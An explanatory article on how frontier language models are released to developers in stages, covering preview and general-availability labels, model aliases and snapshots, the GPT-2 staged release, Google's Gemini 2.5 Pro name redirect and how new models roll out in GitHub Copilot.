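# Staged release of frontier language models to developers: previews, general availability and rollout across coding tools

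## What is released, by whom, and in what stages

Staged release means making a new AI model available in steps instead of to everyone at once. The company that trains the model, called a laboratory (lab), may first give it to a few chosen partners, then to customers who accept an unfinished version, and only later recommend it for everyday business use. Companies that offer the model inside their own products add it on their own schedules. Programmers encounter staged release mostly in coding assistants, where a new model can appear in a colleague's menu before it appears in theirs.

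OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra to developers on 3 September 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A day later GitHub (2026) announced the model for Copilot, its coding assistant. Only subscribers to four of Copilot's plans could use it, and business customers' administrators could block it. It was available in ten places, including the Visual Studio Code editor, a command-line tool and the phone app. GitHub warned that the rollout would be gradual, so eligible subscribers might still have to wait.

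### What the word "model" covers

People use "model" for at least four different things, and a change to one of them need not touch the others.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They come as files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or version number in its name. OpenAI describes snapshots on its *GPT-6 Astra* reference page as a way to "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour stays consistent.

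An endpoint is the address to which a program sends its requests. A request to OpenAI includes both an endpoint, such as Responses, and a model name. OpenAI serves GPT-6 Astra on three of the eighteen endpoints it lists, and a developer who wants the model to call outside tools has to use Responses.

Some model names refer to a fixed version, while others are updated to refer to newer ones. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the 4.6 generation of Claude models, a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` permanently refers to one snapshot, and an improved version gets a new name. For some earlier models, Anthropic also accepts short aliases, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which refer to the most recent dated snapshot. Google likewise offers names for stable versions, which usually do not change, and a "latest" alias that it updates with every new release.

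A coding assistant is a product built around the model endpoint. It adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as file search or a command shell. GitHub uses its own filters to check prompts and answers for harmful content and, in some settings, for matches with public code. On its own interface, OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra with a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation for review. Two products built on the same snapshot can therefore behave differently, so testing one only partly shows a developer what to expect from the other.

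### From the lab to the developer

The lab acts first, deciding whether anyone outside may use the model, which customers qualify, which endpoints offer it and when service ends. It can continue to restrict who uses a model even after declaring it ready. In September 2026 OpenAI described its life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind as "generally available", but only organisations it had approved could use it.

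The next party is the platform, a company that offers a lab's model inside its own product or cloud. One example is Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 1 June 2026 OpenAI announced that customers could use GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 there, through an endpoint compatible with OpenAI's own Responses interface. A cloud platform chooses the regions, addresses and names under which customers reach a model. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, lists two endpoints for the model, one of them only in Oregon. A coding platform chooses which plans and surfaces include it. A surface is a place in a product where a person can use a model; GitHub applies the word to editors, the command line, and the agents and chat windows on its website.

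Sometimes several companies host a lab's models for the same coding tool. Copilot's Claude models, for example, run on the servers of AWS, Anthropic and Google Cloud. A tool can also offer a model without the lab's involvement in hosting it. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.7 Code, and Copilot runs the model on infrastructure that GitHub and Microsoft manage, without sending customers' prompts to Moonshot. Moonshot therefore cannot shut off Copilot's access to the model. GitHub warns that the model may be "less aligned" than others in Copilot, with a higher risk of harmful output, and tells customers to run their own evaluations before they enable it.

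At a business customer, administrators then control which models developers can use. GitHub lets an enterprise's administrators set most policies centrally or leave the choice to the organisations within the enterprise. They can switch a given model on everywhere, make it optional, or write a rule for chosen organisations. According to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*, a generally available model follows the enterprise's default setting until someone configures it, while preview models, open-weight models and a few models with different data-retention terms start switched off. If a user has licences from two organisations in one enterprise, the looser policy usually applies, but if the licences come from two enterprises, the stricter one almost always does.

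Developers choose from the remaining models, except on Copilot's free and student plans, where GitHub offers only automatic model selection. Developers can also use what GitHub calls "bring your own key" to connect Copilot to a model on their own machine or at an outside provider, which may give them access to a model that GitHub has not yet added. Enterprises have a policy setting for this too.

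### Staging by audience, by traffic and by surface

When a company announces that a model is "rolling out", it may mean any of three things.

- **Staging by audience** widens the group of people who may use the model, for example from partners to volunteers to all paying customers.
- **Staging by traffic** raises the share of users or requests that the new model serves, within a group already entitled to it. Engineers call the small first share the canary, and they watch it for faults before they raise the share.
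- **Staging by surface** adds the model to one tool after another.

Take an invented model, Alder, that an invented lab supplies to an invented coding platform.

| Date | Audience: who may use Alder | Traffic: how many of them get it | Surface: where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 30 companies that the lab picked | All | The lab's own endpoint |
| 6 April | Platform customers who opt in to a preview | All | Web chat and one editor |
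| 4 May | Everyone on a paid plan | 2% | Web chat, three editors, command line |
| 6 May | Everyone on a paid plan | 25% | Web chat, three editors, command line |
| 8 May | Everyone on a paid plan | All | Web chat, three editors, command line |
| 1 June | Everyone on a paid plan | All | The same, plus the phone app |

On 5 May, a programmer with a paid plan cannot find Alder in her editor. Her plan qualifies and her editor supports the model, but she is outside the 2%. A colleague has Alder in his editor but not in the phone app. Someone at a bank will not see it even on 8 May, because the bank's administrator has turned it off. All three might report that Alder "isn't out yet", and a support desk would have to give each a different answer.

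The distinction also affects what a provider can learn. If the platform picks its 2% at random, those subscribers resemble the other 98%, and engineers can compare the two groups over the same hours. The lab's 30 partners are not representative of its customers, however carefully they test. A new surface brings a new system prompt and new tools, so the phone app can have faults that could not have appeared in the web chat.

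A provider can stage a release by splitting traffic, without any change to the model menu. When it moves an alias from an old snapshot to a new one, it can send a few per cent of requests to the new snapshot first, while all users keep entering the same model name.

### GPT-2 and the scale from closed to open

GPT-2 is the best-known early case of a staged language model release. *Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, described a model that could write coherent paragraphs after training only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", in particular deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

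That first version was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. In May OpenAI began calling its refusal a "staged release" and published a version about a quarter of full size. A version with 774 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) followed in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI used the intervals to study possible misuse, partly through agreements with outside research institutions.

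People in the field disagreed about the decision from the start. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider the misuse of released models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai group's site, made the case for release, which its author thought had received little thoughtful attention.

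According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy but later dropped the plan. Other groups chose to withhold models. OpenAI noted in its August update that Hugging Face had decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and that the developers of GROVER, a similar system, had held back their larger versions.

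When OpenAI released the final version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without any release. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse does not settle the dispute, because the result would be the same whether the precaution worked or there was little to guard against.

OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, which differs from the three kinds of staging in the Alder example. At each stage, it released a larger model that anyone could download. Once people had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could not undo the release.

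Four years later Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed GPT-2 on a scale of six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged release: the developer opens the system in steps over a set period.
3. Hosted access: people use the model through the developer's own web page or app.
4. Cloud or API access: programs send requests to the model over a network (an API is an interface between programs).
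5. Downloadable: people can take the weights away, though some components, such as the training data, may stay private.
6. Fully open: every component is available to all.

The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit it and the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. Solaiman found that limits on access became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. She notes that developers can also combine gating, which means selecting who gets access, with hosted, API or downloadable access.

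Staged release fits a little awkwardly on this scale because it describes a change in access over time, while the other levels describe fixed degrees of access. Solaiman allows for this by classifying GPT-2 under its original release method and noting that it might count as downloadable today. Developers can also lose control of a staged release. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days.

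The names for these stages come from ordinary software. Long before language models, software companies gave unfinished versions to willing customers, tried updates on a small share of their servers, and declared "general availability" once they were ready to sell and support a product. The trial on a few servers is called a "canary" release, after the birds that coal miners carried underground to warn them of gas. The methods are harder to apply to language models than the names, because a broken program often crashes or returns an error that an engineer can count, while a model that has got worse still answers in fluent sentences.

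### What changed when labs began to host their models

A lab that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a chosen platform, and customers receive only the model's outputs. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list two separate release measures in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. In a staged release of weights, the developer watches how people use the model through an API and publishes the weights later if it is confident that the risk is small. In a gradual release of access, the developer admits more customers over time and can update or shut down every copy if a problem appears. Once weights become public, through release or theft, no one can decommission the model. The stages of a hosted release can therefore be reversed, unlike those of GPT-2's weight release. On 12 May 2026, for example, OpenAI removed its image models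 DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API.

The same control lets a provider replace a model without the customer seeing it happen, most plainly through an alias. OpenAI tells developers in *Chat Latest* that it will regularly update the snapshot behind the name `chat-latest`, and it recommends other models for production use. It introduced the alias on 5 May 2026 and logged five further updates by 24 November.

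Fixed names give more protection against changes, but that protection is incomplete. Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a Claude name will not change, but the promise does not cover the surrounding systems. These include the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into words. Anthropic advises customers who notice odd behaviour under a previously stable name to suspect an update to these systems first.

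OpenAI has also made such changes. In February 2026 it sped up GPT-5.2 by about 40% and said the weights were unchanged. On 25 September it fixed a fault in image input for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. Customers knew of these changes because OpenAI announced them. A developer who sees only an endpoint's answers has no direct way to check whether the weights behind it have changed.

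## What the labels preview and general availability promise

Providers label a model "preview" or "generally available" to tell customers how much stability and support to expect. GitHub defines three stages for Copilot's features and models. In a private preview, a small group of invited customers tries a feature or model that may change significantly in response to their feedback. A public preview is open to every eligible customer who opts in, and the feature or model works but may have limitations or change. At general availability (GA), GitHub fully supports the feature or model and recommends it for production use.

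These definitions set no notice period for changes and no service level, which is a promised share of the time that a service will work. GitHub's separate Data Protection Agreement covers many preview features, so customers can test those without breaching their compliance rules. It does not cover all previews, so a company has to check GitHub's list before sending confidential code to one.

### How providers' promises compare

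Google offers Gemini models to developers through the Gemini API and through a Google Cloud platform long known as Vertex AI, which is mainly for enterprise customers. The two services have separate rules.

On the Gemini API, Google sorts model names into experimental, preview, stable and "latest". Google releases experimental models to gather feedback and get new work to developers quickly. Preview models usually cost money and may have tighter limits on how many requests a customer can send.

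Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred customers from using any service marked "Preview" for production. By July 2026, however, the Gemini API's documentation stated that a preview model "may be used for production".

Google Cloud's default terms for previews are stricter. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limits customers to evaluation and testing. They may not use a preview commercially or disclose its output to a third party, so a consultancy could not show a client what the model had written. The terms exempt a list of products from both restrictions. The version of 22 April 2026 named twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The current list is longer and includes the category "Paid Generative AI Preview Products". Customers can therefore have very different rights to two models with the same preview label, and only the contract shows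 which rights apply.

The table compares these promises. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it lists the rules attached to model names, because a fixed name offers some of the stability that Google and GitHub promise through labels.

| Provider and label | What may change, and with what notice | Use in production |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub: private preview | May change significantly after feedback | No recommendation |
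| GitHub: public preview | May have limitations or change | No recommendation |
| GitHub: GA | Full support | Recommended |
| Google, Gemini API: experimental | Endpoints may change or disappear | Typically unsuitable |
| Google, Gemini API: preview | At least two weeks' notice before deprecation | Allowed |
| Google, Gemini API: latest | Moves with each release; two weeks' notice of breaking changes | A specific stable model is the usual advice |
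| Google, Gemini API: stable | "Usually" does not change | Recommended for most apps |
| Google Cloud: preview | Separate terms for pre-GA products apply | Barred, except for listed products |
| Google Cloud: stable | Google announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out | Supported from the day of release |
| OpenAI: snapshot | The version stays fixed | No general rule |
| OpenAI: `chat-latest` | OpenAI updates it regularly | OpenAI recommends other models |
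| Anthropic: model names since Claude 4.6 | Weights and configuration stay fixed | No general rule |

### A label describes a service

No entry in the table requires a model to have passed a safety test. "Recommended for production" means the provider will support the model and expects businesses to rely on it. A customer still has to find out whether the model writes insecure code or follows malicious instructions hidden in a file. Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public when Fortune (2025) reported that it had no model card, the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and limits.

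GitHub comes closest to warning about quality in its rules for "evaluation models", a group that includes open-weight models. GitHub reports in its list of supported models that some of these may do worse than others on security-related prompts, and advises customers to check the code with a range of models and thorough human review. It may add, update or remove evaluation models without notice.

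Because the label applies to the service, the same model, or nearly the same model, can have two labels at once. In May 2026 Copilot offered Claude Opus 4.6 as generally available while the model's fast mode was still in public preview. GPT-5 mini was also generally available, but Raptor mini, a fine-tuned version of it, was in preview. Goldeneye, a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.1-Codex, was still available in preview even though GitHub had retired GPT-5.1-Codex itself from Copilot on 1 April.

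Google's two services also label the same models differently. Google Cloud has listed the video model Veo 3.1 as stable since 17 November 2025, but the Gemini API still offered it only as a preview in October 2026. When Google retired older Veo models from the Gemini API in June 2026, it told customers to move either to the Veo 3.1 preview there or to the generally available version on Google Cloud. Developers who needed a supported version therefore had to change services. Conversely, the Gemini API has offered Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 as generally available since 27 August 2026, while Google Cloud's preview terms list it among products that are not yet generally available.

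### The Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`. On 4 April it added a preview for paying customers, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. In the Gemini app, the model kept its experimental label until 8 May, when Google changed it to "preview", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (2025).

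On 6 May Google released a new version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and made the older preview name point to it. Programs that requested the March model now received answers from the May model. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the change for Google that same day, which gave developers no time to prepare. The announcement came near the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post about better coding performance. He wrote that "no action is required to use the improved model" and that the price would stay the same.

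The programmer Simon Willison, who maintains a tool that connects to Gemini, rushed out an update for the new model name before he reached an easily missed sentence saying that the old name now pointed to the new model too. Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, objected that a name with a clear date in it could suddenly start pointing to a new model.

#### What developers had relied on

*Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, made the main complaint. It accepted that Google's documentation allowed previews to change or disappear, but objected to this happening to a model with a date in its name. It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had taught developers to read a dated name as a fixed snapshot, and that Google had never written that its dates meant anything else. It asked Google to restore the March model or, failing that, to promise that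 dated names would always refer to the same model and that only names containing "latest" would switch to a new one.

One developer reported that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes because the May model spent far longer on hidden reasoning. Another had requested the March model and posted the record returned with the response, which listed the May model instead. The record also showed that the model had used 8,192 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), the request's entire output limit. The developer suspected that hidden reasoning had used them all. In a separate thread, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a developer wrote that critical support was "vanishing without warning".

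The redirect also disrupted benchmarking. According to the thread, the team behind Aider, a coding benchmark, had found a mistake in its published cost figures for the March model but could not rerun the test because the name now led to a different model. Anyone who benchmarked `preview-03-25` after 6 May without noticing the change would have tested the wrong model.

Some participants in the thread investigated the change themselves. One developer pointed to a public benchmark of how well models recall long fiction, where the two preview names now had almost identical scores while the experimental March name kept its higher one. These scores are consistent with the preview names leading to the same model and the experimental name still leading to the original.

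The same developer then reported tests on Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud platform. The testers fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so a model should give nearly the same answer each time. They compared the text, the token counts and the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. The March and May names produced completely different results, whereas the March preview matched the March experimental model. For a time, then, the March name led to the May model on the Gemini API but to the March model on Vertex AI.

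The evidence that the May model was worse is weaker. People who join a complaint thread are not a fair sample of users, and the model ranked first on WebDev Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between the web apps they build. One participant was disappointed with the new preview on Aider's Rust tests, then lowered the temperature to 0.5 and found that it did very well. Some of the lost performance may therefore have come from settings that suited the old model better. Whether the model or the settings were at fault matters little to a business with a working product, because even a better model can break an application tuned to its predecessor.

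#### What the terms allowed, and how Google replied

Google had a strong contractual position because its December 2024 terms ruled out using previews in production. It went further for experimental models in documentation from early March 2025, where it wrote that it could swap one for another "without prior notice". According to the developers, though, Google swapped the model behind the preview name, while the experimental name still led to the original model.

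Several people on the forum took Google's side. One argued that `preview-03-25` had never been a stable model and that nobody should hold previews to the standards of stable models. Another asked what the complainers thought "not for production" meant. The thread's author replied that a date is useless unless it identifies a version. Another developer would have preferred Google to switch off the endpoint, because an outage is obvious immediately, while a silent change can take hours to trace.

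If Google removes a model name, every program that uses it fails immediately. If Google redirects the name to another model, most programs keep running, perhaps with no visible difference, but some will misbehave and their owners will look for the fault in their own code. One participant reported doing this for hours. The terms gave developers no right to the March model, but nothing in them suggested that requests for it would go to a different model instead of returning an error.

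The thread's author later added to its title that Google had formally responded after eight days. In June a participant wrote that Google had still not explained what its dated names meant. Another reported that Kilpatrick had promised the GA release would "close the gaps" between the March and May models. Google released another preview on 5 June and wrote that it had addressed feedback on the previous version by improving the model's style and structure. The stable `gemini-2.5-pro` followed on 17 June.

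On 26 June Google redirected both older preview names to the stable model. In less than three months, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` had pointed to three different models on the Gemini API. Google's release notes don't mention the first model being restored, and list the name for shutdown on 2 December 2025.

### Dated names, aliases and unchanged names

Trouble arises when a name looks fixed and is not, or when an alias moves further than its users expected.

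Aliases work differently even within Google. An auto-updated alias on Google Cloud always points to the latest stable model, while a "latest" name on the Gemini API can point to a stable, preview or experimental release. In January 2026 Google moved both `gemini-pro-latest` and `gemini-flash-latest` to preview models, so customers using those names could end up on a preview they hadn't chosen.

Google has also narrowed its promise to notify customers of changes. In July 2026 it promised to email them two weeks before it changed the version behind any "latest" name. By October the promise covered only "breaking changes". That phrase usually means changes that make a program fail, such as the removal of a setting, so it probably would not cover a switch to a model that writes worse summaries.

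Google continued to redirect preview names after 2025. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March. This gave developers eleven days' notice, which a developer in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) pointed out was less than the promised two weeks. On 9 March, Google recorded the model as shut down and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although Google's *Gemini deprecations* had earlier defined a shutdown as the point when the endpoint is no longer available.

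In October 2026 the practice reached generally available models. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash as GA on 13 August, with an introductory price due to last until 31 December. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated the model and began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash, routing requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The release notes contain no earlier warning of either change, although Google keeps a separate page for deprecations. More changes may follow, since a heading dated 1 December 2026 in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* mentions further deprecations and "automatic routing for Argon", the most capable Gemini model.

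Google Cloud, by contrast, usually responds to a request for a retired model with a "404" error, the standard web code for "not found". The customer's program stops working, but nobody mistakes another model for the retired one.

A provider can also replace a model by putting new weights behind the same name. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of models' language habits, record that on 25 September 2026, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it under the same API name with a version that repeated itself less. They conclude that the name of a live service does not guarantee fixed weights, and that researchers must note both the name they used and when they collected the model's answers.

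Some services return the model version with each answer, as the Gemini API did in May 2025, and a developer's program can store it and raise an alert when it changes. But this relies on the provider's own report, and the version may stay the same when the provider releases new weights under an old name. Developers can also run a small set of saved test questions every day, though this shows only that the answers have changed, not why.

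### Previews that last for months

A model can stay in preview for many months, or be withdrawn before it reaches general availability. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and Wu and colleagues found it still in preview on 1 October, more than seven months later. GitHub also had it in public preview. Gemini 3 Flash was in preview even longer, from 17 December 2025 until at least mid-October 2026. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro after less than four months, while it was still in preview.

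Long previews leave cautious customers without a stable model to move to. In a forum thread, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a company that ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in production wrote that Google planned to deprecate them on 17 June 2026, while the newer models it could see were all previews. The company had to choose between models that were about to lose support and models that Google could withdraw at two weeks' notice. Google released a stable Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, which provided a replacement for 2.5 Flash but not for 2.5 Pro. In September, Google said it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice, but only to people who had used them before.

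The arrangement benefits Google because customers can build live products on Gemini 3.1 Pro and pay for it, while Google can still replace it quickly. The preview label no longer reliably separates trial use from production use. Preview and general availability now differ mainly in the notice and support customers get.

GA also does not mean that the public has tried a model first. Google's release notes list Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon as generally available from launch, without a public preview. Few outside developers could have used Gemini 3.7 Flash before Google recommended it for production, whereas they had used Gemini 3.1 Pro for months while it was labelled a preview.

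### Long-term support and base models

Frequent changes are especially hard on large companies, whose security reviews can take months. GitHub addresses this with long-term support (LTS), an ordinary software term for a version that its maker promises to maintain while newer ones are released. On 18 March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced the first LTS model for Copilot, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and committed to keep it available for a full year so that enterprises would have time for their own security and safety reviews. GitHub (2026) had declared the model generally available on 9 February, as it began to roll it out, but still expected customers to do their own checks, which suggests that GA settles little about whether a model meets a company's security and safety requirements.

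The commitment covers only the Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise plans, so GitHub can retire GPT-5.3-Codex from individual plans on its standard timetable. GitHub is also mainly promising to keep the model available. It describes an LTS model as stable enough to build around, but does not say that the filters, system prompt and other parts of Copilot around the model will all stay the same for the year.

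GitHub's documents give different start dates for the year-long commitment. The announcement counts from the model's launch on 5 February 2026 and ends the commitment on 4 February 2027. GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* counts from the date of designation, 18 March, which would add about six weeks. Because the announcement gives an exact end date, a careful customer would plan around it. On that reading, a company that first heard of the commitment on 18 March had about ten and a half months of guaranteed use, and a long review would take up a good part of that time.

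GPT-5.3-Codex is also Copilot's base model, which is a separate commitment. Copilot uses the base model when an organisation has not enabled any others, for instance because its internal review is unfinished. GitHub allows 60 days between naming a new base model and switching it on for every Business and Enterprise customer, so that they can update their editor extensions. GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) confirmed the switch from GPT-4.1 on 17 May.

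GitHub therefore makes the first choice of model for an organisation that has approved none. It justified choosing GPT-5.3-Codex partly by citing the model's high "code survival rate" among enterprise customers. The term suggests a measure of how much of a model's code developers keep, which is relevant to whether they find it useful but does not show that the code is secure. The change could also affect costs, because when GitHub announced it, requests to GPT-4.1 did not count against a customer's allowance of premium requests, while each request to GPT-5.3-Codex counted as one.

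Administrators have even less control over utility models, a small group of models that run background features across GitHub. Enterprises cannot turn them off, and GitHub advises customers to monitor them for compliance.

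## How a new model reaches users of GitHub Copilot and other coding tools

GitHub follows much the same steps each time it adds a model to Copilot. Its staff try the model, then GitHub announces it for particular plans and surfaces, and then gradually enables it for subscribers whose administrators allow it. GPT-6 Astra, which reached Copilot on 4 September 2026, is a typical recent example.

### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

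GitHub tested Astra before announcing it, and reported in the announcement that the model checked its work as it went, confirmed its results before declaring a task done, and did better on long coding tasks than earlier OpenAI models while taking fewer steps. GitHub published no scores and did not describe the tasks. OpenAI had released Astra only the day before the announcement, so GitHub either had early access or finished testing in about a day.

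GitHub is often this brief about its tests. For Gemini 4 Argon, GitHub (2026) reported gains over earlier Gemini models "on every coding benchmark" but did not name the benchmarks. GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) is more specific, reporting that in code review GPT-6.2 Sol found almost double the number of genuine problems that GPT-6.1 Sol did. In describing these tests, GitHub does not mention whether the models write secure code or resist malicious instructions, though it may well test for both.

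According to the announcement, GitHub charges OpenAI's list price for Astra and bills by usage, so a long agent session costs more than a short question. Subscribers to Copilot Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise could choose the model, but not those on the cheaper Pro plan. GitHub nevertheless tells administrators in its guide to release stages that generally available models are for "all customers".

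Pro subscribers lost access to OpenAI's most capable models that spring. GitHub (2026) included Pro subscribers when it added GPT-5.4 in March, but excluded them when it added GPT-5.5 and counted each request to that model as 7.5 requests against a customer's allowance. In July, GitHub gave Pro subscribers the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, but reserved the most capable, Sol, for Pro+ and above. Cost probably explains these limits, since GitHub describes Luna as the cheapest of the family and Sol as the one for the most demanding work.

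Astra became available in ten places at once: Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains' editors, Xcode, Eclipse, the command line, the Copilot app, GitHub's website, its phone app, and the coding agent, which works on tasks in the background. GitHub used to add new models to these in stages. GPT-5 began on the website, in Visual Studio Code and in the phone app, and GitHub extended it to four more editors five days later (*OpenAI GPT-5 is now available in public preview in Visual Studio*, 2025). In January 2026, GPT-5.2-Codex took twelve days to reach the same four editors (*GPT-5.2-Codex is now available in Visual Studio*, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex became generally available on 9 February, but GitHub (2026) did not announce it for the website and Visual Studio until 25 February.

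An outdated editor can also prevent a developer from using a new model. GPT-5.4, for example, needed at least version 1.104.1 of Visual Studio Code. GitHub warned that even on supported versions, prompting and model settings would work best in the newest release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, GitHub lists better prompting and responses from version 1.108 onward. Two developers who pick the same model may therefore get answers of different quality if one has an older editor.

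GitHub titled its Astra notice "GPT-6 Astra is generally available in GitHub Copilot" but added that "rollout will be gradual". The "generally available" label concerns support, so GitHub can apply it before every eligible subscriber has the model. On 4 September, a subscriber could meet every condition in the notice and still not have Astra. GitHub gave no percentages, order or end date for the rollout.

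Administrators at business customers could also control access to Astra. Under a default that GitHub had finished introducing three days earlier, the model was on unless an administrator had blocked it or switched off the default.

Once a developer selected Astra, Copilot applied its usual filters for harmful content and for matches with public code. GitHub says the harmful-content filter blocks such content before the user sees it. Because both filters work independently of the model, they offer some protection while GitHub has little experience with a new model. GitHub does not describe either filter as a check for security holes or faulty logic, so developers still have to look for those themselves.

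### From preview first to general availability at launch

In 2025 GitHub usually released a new model in preview and declared it generally available some weeks later. It announced a public preview of GPT-5 on 7 August, the day OpenAI launched the model (GitHub, 2025), and declared it generally available on 9 September (GitHub, 2025). By late 2026 GitHub usually declared new models generally available on their first day in Copilot. The table gives a sample of releases from both years, with a dash where the lab's launch date is uncertain.

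| Model | Lab's launch | First label in Copilot | Later GA in Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Public preview, 7 August 2025 | 9 September 2025 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | Public preview, 23 September 2025 | Uncertain; retired 17 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Public preview, 13 November 2025 | 17 December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Public preview, 24 November 2025 | By May 2026 |
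| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Public preview, 11 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | GA, 14 January 2026 | GA from the start |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | GA, 9 February 2026 | GA from the start |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Public preview, by May 2026 | Still in preview in June 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | GA, 5 March 2026 | GA from the start |
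| GPT-5.5 | — | GA, by 1 May 2026 | GA from the start |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | GA, 9 June 2026 | GA from the start |
| GPT-5.6 family | — | "Now available", July 2026 | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | — | "Now available", 3 September 2026 | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | GA, 4 September 2026 | GA from the start |
| Gemini 4 Argon | — | GA, 13 October 2026 | GA from the start |
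| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | GA, 9 November 2026 | GA from the start |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | — | GA, 10 November 2026 | GA from the start |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | — | GA, 17 November 2026 | GA from the start |

The Copilot dates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are less reliable than the rest because they come from an AI-generated page, lzwjava's *GPT-5 Series Release Timeline 2025-2026*. ITdaily's *GPT-5.2 now generally available in GitHub Copilot* supports the claim that GPT-5.2 left preview, and GitHub's notice confirms GPT-5.1's initial release label.

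All five models from 2025 began in public preview. GitHub stopped doing this for OpenAI's models well before GPT-5.5. It released GPT-5.2-Codex as generally available on 14 January 2026 (GitHub, 2026), and none of the later OpenAI models in the sample started with a preview label. If the less reliable dates are right, GPT-5.2 spent only six days in preview, compared with 33 for GPT-5 and 34 for GPT-5.1.

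Anthropic's models followed a similar course. GitHub (2025) introduced Claude Opus 4.5 as a preview in November 2025, but Fable 5 was generally available on its first day in Copilot. So was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which GitHub (2026) added in September 2026. Google's models made this change later. In a notice that appears beside *GPT-4.1 deprecated*, GitHub still labelled Gemini 3.1 Pro a preview while adding it to the command line and the cloud agent. By November, when GitHub (2026) added Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new models were also generally available at launch.

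Other exceptions include variants such as the fast modes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, which GitHub still released as previews. GitHub has also left the label out of some notices, calling Gemini 3.8 Flash "now available" (GitHub, 2026) and using similar wording for Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The sample leans towards OpenAI and omits many models, so it is better evidence of a general shift than of an exact date for each lab.

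Releasing models in preview first gave customers less protection than the word "preview" suggests. Every paid plan had access to GPT-5 during its preview, and business administrators had to opt in both during the preview and after general availability. The preview did give GitHub a month of ordinary use before it recommended the model for production. When a model is generally available at launch, GitHub has to base that recommendation on private testing by itself and the lab.

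### Who has to agree to a new model

Until August 2026, developers at business customers could use most new Copilot models only after an administrator enabled them. GitHub applied this rule to GPT-5 in 2025 and still applied it in July 2026, when it described the policy for the GPT-5.6 models as "off by default". Individual subscribers gave their own consent, for instance by selecting GPT-5 or GPT-5.2-Codex and confirming a one-time prompt.

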